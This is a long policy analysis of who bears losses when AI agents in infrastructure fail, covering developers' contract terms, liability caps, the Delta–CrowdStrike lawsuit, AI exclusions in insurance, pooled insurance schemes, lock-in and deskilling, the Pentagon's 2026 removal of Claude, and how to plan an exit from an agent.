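
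### What suppliers' terms leave to the customer

A liability cap limits what a supplier will pay, whatever the customer loses. Most contracts also exclude some kinds of loss, typically lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to pay what the other party owes to someone else. A duty to supervise makes one party responsible for checking the agent's work, which gives the other party a defence if nobody checked.

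The table compares the published business terms of two major developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI column combines the May 2025 version of the company's Services Agreement with its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November. The Anthropic column comes from that company's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
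| Cap | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Indirect losses, including lost profits, production and data |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
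| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its own applications or content, or to use that breaches the agreement | Claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaches certain policies |
| Supervision | Customer answers for what its agents do and must oversee them | Customer decides where human review is appropriate |

The most important difference concerns gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness). ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that OpenAI's version dated 1 January 2026 kept gross negligence as an exception to its limit on liability. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law permits, and many legal systems do not let a company contract out of responsibility for deliberate harm.

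Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to cover a customer whose agent injures somebody, and their indemnities may even require the customer to reimburse them. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient could make a model developer pay in full, since the patient never agreed to any liability cap. If the vendor had built its agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI could then ask the vendor for reimbursement, because the claim relates to the vendor's application. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but a claim about an agent that acted on a three-hour-old temperature reading arguably relates to the vendor's inputs.

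OpenAI's terms for agents require "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what the agents do. This is partly reasonable, because only the operator knows what it has connected to the agent. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment reviewed commands badly, so an operator that accepts this duty may be agreeing to answer for mistakes its staff will mostly miss.

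Anthropic also accepts no liability for customers' losses when it suspends the service, for example because of an attack. If the developer has to switch off a dangerous model overnight, the utility pays to run the pumps by hand.

### A €10 million outage

Suppose an agent causes an outage that costs its operator €10 million. The operator pays the vendor €200,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. The operator's insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI.

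| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vendor, up to its cap | €200,000 |
| Operator's insurer | €0 |
| Operator | €9,800,000 |

The operator recovers at most 2% of its loss. To recover anything, it has to show that the vendor broke the contract or was careless, which is difficult if the vendor sold the agent "as is". If €9.9 million of the loss is lost profit, which is excluded, the operator can claim only the remaining €100,000, or 1%.

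Liability caps apply to every contract in the supply chain. If a faulty model update caused the same loss at all 200 utilities that bought Aldmoor's agent, they would lose €2 billion in total, and their vendor would owe them at most €40 million. If the vendor had paid the model developer €4 million over the past year, it could recover no more than that, so the developer would bear at most 0.2% of the loss its update caused.

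There is a good argument for capping vendors' liability. A vendor charging €200,000 usually cannot tell whether an outage would cost a customer €10,000 or €10 million. The customer can estimate this much better and can keep a fallback ready. If vendors had to cover every customer's losses, they would charge everyone more, including customers with little at stake. The argument is weaker when only the vendor could have prevented the failure.

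### Why a capped vendor takes too little care

Suppose a vendor could cut the yearly chance of a €50 million loss from 2% to 1% by spending €300,000 a year on thorough testing of its agent. The vendor itself would bear at most €5 million of that loss.

average loss prevented = (0.02 − 0.01) × €50 million = €500,000

vendor's share of that saving = (0.02 − 0.01) × €5 million = €50,000

The tests are worth €200,000 more than they cost, but the vendor would lose €250,000 by paying for them. It would pay only if its exposure were at least €30 million.

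If the remaining €45 million falls on the operator, it would gain by paying the vendor €300,000 to run the tests, which save it €450,000 on average. To make that deal, the operator has to know that the tests exist and be able to check that the vendor ran them. With 200 operators using the same agent, each may also wait for another to pay. If the loss instead falls on patients and households, nobody who would benefit from the tests is party to the contract.

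A vendor also has more to lose than its capped liability. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's accounts filed in March 2026, records about $178 million in expenses, after insurance, related to the July 2024 outage over two financial years. A well-known vendor therefore has a stronger reason to take care than the formula suggests, though this added incentive is weaker for a small vendor that customers barely know.

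Removing the cap would not help if the vendor could not pay. A company with only €5 million faces the same calculation even if the law makes it strictly liable for the full €50 million, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns. Steven Shavell called such companies "judgment proof" in 1986. A rich company can get much the same protection by selling a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Operators can ask for the vendor's accounts, a guarantee from its parent company or proof of insurance, but the people an agent might injure have no chance to do so.

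### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike tests whether liability caps hold when the customer's loss is very large. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update and put its loss at $500 million. Fortune (2024) reported that a lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company's liability should be less than $10 million. Delta would then recover less than 2% of its loss, almost the same share as in the invented outage.

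Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Much of the case depends on whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because, according to TechTarget, proving that would override the contract's limit on liability. CrowdStrike denies gross negligence and blames Delta's own computer systems for the slow recovery.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's lawsuit and let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without routine testing or a staged rollout. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she also let a computer trespass claim continue, because Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates.

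Other parts of the ruling favored CrowdStrike. The judge narrowed the fraud claim, rejecting it for anything CrowdStrike said before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The judge was also not persuaded by Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using a negligence claim to recover losses that its contract already governs. She reasoned that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule.

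Transportation Today concludes that the cap will probably limit any damages, but CrowdStrike's lawyer also predicts this, and the judge did not decide the question. Georgia courts dismiss a claim this early only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling does not show that Delta's evidence is strong. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, and no later ruling appears to have followed, so the cap remains untested in court more than two years after the outage.

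In January 2026, a federal judge let passengers pursue some of their claims against Delta (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Passengers also sued CrowdStrike directly but lost, and a federal appeals court upheld that result in May (Fifth Circuit, 2026). An operator of agents could likewise be sued by its customers while its contract with a supplier limits how much of the loss it can pass on.

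The trespass claim may be especially useful to operators. If a vendor changes an agent after the operator has refused automatic updates in writing, the operator may have a claim without having to prove carelessness.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Insurance could cover much of the loss that liability caps leave uncovered. Older policies often cover AI by default because they don't mention it, which insurers call "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick observes that insurers are now replacing silent cover with explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than cover it.

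The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people or damages their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

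| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved | If Aldmoor and its vendor held American policies |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel | The utility has no cover for the dialysis patient's claim |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | The patient's claim stays covered |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | The vendor has no cover for injuries its agent causes |

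A utility told it has "an AI exclusion" therefore needs to know which one. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI. The definition covers trained systems able "to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly includes an agent that runs on a language model, and it might include a program that only forecasts demand, if a forecast counts as a response.

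The phrase "arising out of" could cause more trouble, because American courts often read it broadly. At Aldmoor, the misfiled repair, the unsafe pressure limit and the agent all contributed to the harm, but an insurer could still refuse the whole claim because an agent was involved. The exclusion also gives the utility a reason to blame the clerk or the duty engineer, since its insurer would pay for their mistakes. An investigator should therefore find out what the operator's policy excludes before relying on the operator's account of the cause.

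Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions and expects them to adopt some version quickly. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, in an Australian trade publication, reports that insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them.

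The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. It excludes any use or development of AI, and even failing to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. It is hard to say what such a policy would still cover for a company that uses AI in most of its work.

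Lam defends exclusions, arguing that insurers who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. McMullin thinks competition could limit exclusions, because customers may prefer policies without them and some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium.

### New policies and old disputes

Some insurers already sell cover for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against models that perform worse than promised. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims over AI tools that fail. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that appeared the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits.

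Insurance policies that pay when an agent's performance falls could fail to cover the failures that matter most in infrastructure. Aldmoor's sub-agent searched only one maintenance district from the first day, so its performance never declined. Before launch, the utility should describe one specific accident to its insurer and get a written answer on whether the policy would pay. A regulator could ask to see that answer, which would be much better evidence than a certificate showing only the total amount of cover.

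Even a policy that covers AI may not pay. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, insurance lawyer David Halbreich warns that what a company tells its insurer about AI governance can become a warranty, and the insurer can refuse a claim if it was untrue. If Aldmoor writes that an engineer approves every change and somebody later bypasses approval on busy nights, the utility could lose its cover. Timing can also prevent payment, because many policies cover only claims made during the policy year, and some also exclude anything that began before a set date. If an agent slowly gets worse over two years, it may be hard to tell how either limit applies.

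Insurance disputes can also last for years. Crowell & Moring report that in January 2026 a Texas court sided with Southwest Airlines against its cyber insurer over a 2016 computer failure. The policy covered up to $10 million of losses above $50 million, and the two sides had disagreed about which losses counted. United Airlines is in a similar dispute over the CrowdStrike outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer refuses to pay, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

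An insurer that pays a claim can try to recover the money from the supplier at fault. In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court let insurers together pursue the software company Blackbaud for their policyholders' losses from a ransomware attack (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*). Insurers with hundreds of similar claims can afford expert evidence that one small operator could not. But an insurer claiming in its customer's place is normally bound by the customer's contract, including any cap on liability.

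### Compulsory insurance

The law could require vendors and operators to carry insurance, as it does for drivers. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal for strict liability would have required it for operators of high-risk AI, though it would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million per accident.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of firms too poor to pay. If the vendor in the earlier example has to insure the full €50 million, a premium that just covers the average loss is €1 million a year. Running the tests lowers the premium to €500,000, which saves the vendor more than the €300,000 the tests cost. A patient can also collect from the insurer even if the vendor goes bankrupt.

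All this depends on the insurer being able to tell a tested agent from an untested one. If it charges both the same premium, the vendor again has no reason to pay for the tests. Insurers set fire premiums using long records of similar buildings. They have no such record for agents that control pumps, and a new model can make last year's record a poor guide to this year. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found about eleven times as many AI lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. These are little help to insurers because most cases so far have been about matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

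The other objection is that agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 200 operators, each with a 1% chance a year of a €10 million loss:

| How failures occur | Average yearly cost | A very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each operator | €20 million | More than €70 million, about once in 1,000 years |
| At all 200 together, through a shared model | €20 million | €2 billion, once in 100 years |

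An insurer collecting €25 million a year could cover independent failures with modest reserves, but a single shared failure would cost it 80 years of premiums. Insurers have good reason to worry about this because almost all widely used agents depend on three developers. They can limit how many customers they insure on one model, or buy reinsurance, but another insurer may already have sold cover against the same failure.

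If insurers refused to cover agents, a legal duty to insure would amount to a ban. A ban could be right for an agent whose worst failure nobody can estimate, but it would be a bad outcome for a small water company whose agent is safer than its overworked night staff. A regulator could avoid that outcome by basing the required cover on what the agent can do, so that an agent that only advises engineers needs much less than one that can cut off supply to a district.

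### A pool with a state backstop

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a scheme for nuclear accidents too large for any one insurer. Each power plant has to carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute afterwards, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. The law caps the companies' liability at that total, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

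In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Cristian Trout proposed similar limited but strict liability for developers of the most advanced models, with compulsory insurance. Trout suggested that the state act as insurer of last resort for losses that private insurers cannot cover, and charge developers fees based on experts' estimates of the risk.

If money is collected after an accident, nobody has to calculate an exact premium for something that has never happened. Members also have a reason to watch each other, because they share the cost. After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants, though regulatory pressure and fear for the industry's future probably mattered more than the shared cost.

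A state backstop could also bring insurers back into the market. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers excluded terrorism. Congress passed a law in 2002 that required them to offer cover again and committed the government to paying part of very large losses. In some respects this is a closer precedent for the AI exclusions than nuclear power, because terrorism losses, like AI losses, are correlated and hard to price.

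The state could end up covering the worst losses for free. A developer whose liability stops at €1 billion has as little reason to prevent a €10 billion accident as the vendor in the earlier example had to prevent a €50 million one. Fees would help only if they rose with the risk, and the experts best able to estimate that risk often work for the companies that would pay them. The nuclear scheme is little reassurance here, because no American accident has cost enough to reach its second layer.

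Deciding who should join the pool would also be difficult. Reactors are few, licensed and easy to find, whereas hundreds of companies sell agents, and many start-ups could not pay their share after another company's accident. A pool would make more sense for the handful of developers whose hosted models run most agents. They are rich enough to contribute, and a fault in one of their models is the most likely cause of simultaneous failures. Vendors and operators could carry ordinary compulsory insurance for smaller accidents, and the pool could cover losses above a fixed amount. If an operator runs an open-weight model, the model's developer may not belong to the pool, so the operator would need to carry more insurance or pay a fee to join.

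## Removing agents from systems that depend on them

An operator may need to remove an agent permanently because an insurer has excluded it from coverage, its vendor has gone bankrupt or a regulator no longer trusts it. An emergency fallback only has to keep the service running for hours or days, but a permanent replacement has to do the agent's work for years. Another company's agent is usually the easiest replacement. Giving the work back to people is harder, especially if they have not done it for a long time.

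### Why leaving gets harder

In its first year, Aldmoor Water's pressure agent uses the pump controller, the monitoring system, the maintenance records and the duty engineer's approval screen. Engineers could replace those four connections in a few weeks. Over the next four years, the call centre starts using the agent's records to answer complaints, repair crews start taking their nightly priorities from the agent, and a second agent starts using its forecasts to buy electricity. Each connection is useful, and no single one makes the agent hard to remove. By the fifth year there are 40 connections, including some that the agent's owner never approved.

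The utility's data and procedures also come to depend on the supplier. Staff have refined the standing instructions by trial and error on one model, and another model may respond to them differently. The agent's memory may be in a format that only the supplier's software can read.

Manual skill can disappear through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 20 engineers know how to manage night pressure by hand, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements have only worked with the agent. About 12 of the original engineers remain after five years and seven after ten.

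Competition also makes it harder for a company to remove its agents. Suppose a payment company has annual revenue of €100 million and costs of €97 million, and would spend €5 million more without its agents. If it alone gives them up, it will lose €2 million a year, because it cannot raise its prices while its rivals keep theirs low. If the whole industry gave them up, prices could rise to cover the cost. A water company with a local monopoly has no rivals to undercut it, but a regulator that compares companies' costs puts it under some of the same pressure.

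### Collingridge's dilemma and lock-in

David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Aldmoor could have removed its agent cheaply in the first year, but it had no reason to do so then.

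Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. An operator that follows this advice does not have to predict how its agent will fail, as long as it can easily stop using the agent. Pendleton and colleagues similarly argue for acting early on AI in infrastructure.

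The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a whole market can get stuck in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A customer who would otherwise prefer A values the two at:

value of A = *a* + *r* × *n*ₐ

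value of B = *b* + *r* × *n*ᵦ

Here *a* and *b* are the customer's own valuations, *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and *r* is how much each earlier adopter adds. The customer chooses B anyway once:

*n*ᵦ − *n*ₐ > (*a* − *b*) ÷ *r*

If a utility values vendor A's agent at ten points more than vendor B's, and each earlier customer adds half a point to the value of the agent they chose, the utility will choose B once B is more than 20 customers ahead. Customers who prefer B will choose it anyway, so B then wins every sale. Which agent gets that far ahead depends on chance, and it may be the worse one in the long run.

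Arthur's model fits agents in some ways, since a popular agent has more ready-made connections, more staff trained to use it and better-known faults. But customers in the model choose once and never reconsider, so it explains why new customers keep joining the leader, not what it would cost an existing customer to leave.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better, so the market may not have been stuck with an inferior product. Societies have also abandoned many technologies they depended on heavily. Britain converted more than 13 million customers from gas made from coal and oil to natural gas between 1967 and 1977. Rich countries stopped producing most of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer by 1996, nine years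 after signing a treaty on them. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

These cases are good evidence that dependence can be undone, given money and time. In each case, though, people switched to something that did the same job. Supersonic passenger flight ended in 2003 with no replacement, but few people had depended on it. A utility that wants to leave one vendor will probably find another, so lock-in to a vendor may be temporary. If it wants to stop using agents altogether, it would have to rely on its own staff, who may no longer be able to do the work.

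### Measured losses of skill

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

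That is a large fall for experienced doctors after only three months, but the plausible range is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was also observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the difference. It did not test whether the doctors recovered their skill after working without AI for a while, which an operator planning to remove an agent would most want to know.

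Two randomised experiments tested whether people who use AI gain a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school students, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, while those who could not scored 67%.

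These results matter for the engineers Aldmoor hires after installing the agent. They may watch it lower the pressure a thousand times without learning when lowering it is dangerous. The result for the teachers' version suggests that design can help. For example, the approval screen could ask the engineer to choose a setting before showing the agent's.

Some skills last longer than others when automation takes over the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising instrument failures. The group was small and the automation was conventional. If the same pattern holds in a control room, engineers could still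 set a pump by hand but would be worse at choosing the setting.

### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 is probably the best-documented case of a large organisation giving up an AI model that its staff relied on. Anthropic did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced a ban.

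The Pentagon did not know how much it depended on Claude. In the week Anthropic's products were banned, the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used them, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which the military already used heavily. People familiar with the dispute expected replacing it to take from three months to more than a year.

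A Pentagon memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that contractors had to stop using the products on defence work by the same deadline. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. Exemptions were limited to mission-critical tasks with no viable alternative, and the unit had to have a plan to reduce the risk.

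Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify they had complied. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests", because contractors might struggle to ensure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

#### Where the model was embedded

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, has described giving staff access to AI models embedded in three data platforms: Advana, Maven Smart System and Edge Data Mesh. Claude's best-known role was in Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that developers had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the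 software as well as replace the model.

Claude mostly worked as a chatbot. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said the model sat "on top" of other software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Some staff had also built agents to search large amounts of data, and developers told Air Force Times they would lose these in the switch.

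A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but that rebuilding the surrounding connections and getting security approval would take much longer. Kahn worried that staff who had learned from experience where Claude went wrong would at first keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

#### Finding replacements and moving the deadline

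The Pentagon began testing alternatives at the start of March. It had 25 "power users" from five military theatre commands try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) cites a senior official who said that the models answered the same prompts differently and that rewording the prompts for each model improved the results. The official would not give scores or rankings, so outsiders cannot tell how well the models did. Because the tests took place outside Maven, they also could not show whether Maven's workflows would still run on another model.

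Replacing Claude in a war already under way was slower. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin the transition for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven other AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the companies.

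Air Force Times found that some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or keep the option of returning to Claude in case the Pentagon reversed its decision.

The 6 March memo implied a deadline of 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second memo, dated 2 April, had restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The order was slow to reach contractors. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, although some contractors seem to have heard earlier. The laboratory wanted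 a full list of Anthropic products by 1 August and their removal by 1 September.

On 10 September, eight days after the original deadline, part of the military's classified work still ran on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the transition, estimated that about 90% had moved off Claude (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

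Michael's figure was a spoken estimate, and it is unclear whether it was a share of systems, users or tasks. Network logs showing that requests to the old model had fallen to zero and stayed there would be better evidence that the removal was finished. It is also unclear how Maven moved so quickly. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, had told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon may have shortened the process, or Saunders may have been too pessimistic.

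Opinions of the replacements also conflict. In March a contractor complained to Air Force Times that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than both. The models had changed between March and September, and Michael had a strong incentive to describe the move as a success.

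#### Two courts and two statutes

According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the government had designated the company under two laws, so two courts reviewed the ban. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation and President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using the company's products, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). A week later, the second Pentagon memo repeated the removal order almost word for word but omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The timing suggests that the injunction prompted the change.

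Lin set the designation aside on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, which opposed the ruling, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military must be able to demand more from a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

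The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. It first refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the harm of having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of a restricted model "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

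On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The removal went ahead regardless of the courts' decisions, and Anthropic may have little left to protect at the Pentagon by the time of a final ruling.

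#### How far the case applies to agents

The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its uses in about six months, faster than many insiders expected. But it replaced one supplier with several others and kept using AI, so the case is mainly evidence about changing suppliers. The Pentagon also had rival suppliers eager for the work, a very large budget, and a product to replace that mostly answered questions. A small water company replacing an agent that runs its pumps would have none of these advantages.

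Little is known about what happened when staff had to work without the model. Air Force Times reports that some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. An official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison does not show that the replacement models were worse.

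Michael said the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. The appeals court's worry about a sudden shutdown supports his view, since an outage or a bankruptcy would have caused the same problem without giving the Pentagon 180 days to solve it.

### Huawei equipment in British and American networks

Britain and the United States have had much longer to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their telecoms networks. Both governments feared that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In July 2020 Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that this and earlier restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

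Removing equipment from the core, the part of the network that routes all the traffic, was more urgent. The original deadline was January 2023, but the government extended it to the end of that year because of the pandemic and supply problems. BT, one of the largest operators, missed the later date. It had moved nearly all its core traffic, but some older 2G and 3G services still depended on Huawei. Operators will probably face similar delays when they remove agents, because the last systems that depend on them are often old ones that few people understand.

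In the United States, the main problem was money. Congress passed a law in March 2020 to pay smaller carriers for replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and later provided $1.9 billion. The telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could at first promise carriers only about 40% of what they needed. Some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their rural networks. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, to be repaid from an auction of radio frequencies.

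| | Claude at the Pentagon | Huawei in British 5G | Huawei and ZTE at small US carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | March 2026 | July 2020; legally binding since October 2022 | March 2020 |
| Time allowed | 180 days, restarted in April | Until the end of 2023 for the core and the end of 2027 for the rest | One year from a carrier's first payment, with extensions |
| Who pays | The department and its contractors | Operators | Mostly the federal government |
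| Where it fell short | Use continued past the first deadline | BT missed the extended deadline for the core | Less than half the approved money was available for over two years |
| Latest state | About 90% of classified work moved by 10 September 2026 | Final deadline still a year away | Fully funded since December 2024; many carriers needed extensions |

Engineers had to climb masts to replace Huawei's equipment, but swapping a model may take minutes, so the Huawei timetables are probably too long for agents in offices. They are a better guide for agents connected to old industrial equipment at hundreds of sites. The American experience suggests that a government ordering small utilities to remove an agent should decide who pays before setting a deadline. As at the Pentagon, nobody had to give up the service, because other companies sold equipment that did the same job.

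### Estimating how long an exit will take

An operator can make a rough estimate from the number of connections:

working days = connections × days for each ÷ engineers

Suppose replacing and testing one of Aldmoor's connections takes an engineer 15 working days, and the utility has ten engineers for the job.

| Connections | Total work | Time for ten engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 engineer-days | 60 working days |
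| 85 | 1,275 engineer-days | 128 working days |
| 120 | 1,800 engineer-days | 180 working days |

The Pentagon's deadline of 180 calendar days contained only about 128 working days. In that time, Aldmoor's ten engineers could replace 85 connections. The utility would need at least 14 engineers to replace 120, assuming no holidays or delays.

The estimate also assumes that nobody adds connections in the meantime. Ten engineers replace about 3.3 connections a week. If other departments add two a week, the total falls by only 1.3 a week, and going from 40 to zero takes 150 working days instead of 60. An operator should therefore ban new connections on the first day of an exit.

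Extra engineers do not always make removing an agent faster. If the billing connection cannot move until the customer database has moved, one team has to wait for the other. Security approval can add a fixed delay, however many people are available. An operator can test whether its 15-day figure is realistic by replacing two or three connections, including an old one.

### Preparing to leave before it is necessary

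The written scope should already name everyone who relies on the agent. The dependency list adds what each of them would do without it. To fill gaps, an operator can check invoices and network traffic and ask its software suppliers which models their products use. The Pentagon relied heavily on contractors to report their own use, but Breaking Defense points out that a contractor may not know that an application it bought depends on Anthropic, because software companies often build on one another's products. Testing the fallback can reveal more dependencies if somebody notes who complains while the agent is off.

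A second supplier is useful only if it does not depend on the same model or cloud company as the first. Keeping one ready need not double the cost. Aldmoor could send one task in 20 to a second agent, which would keep the connections working and give staff some experience with it. The utility should also own its standing instructions, test cases and records, in a format that other software can read. Because models respond differently to the same prompts, the utility will still have to adjust the instructions for each model.

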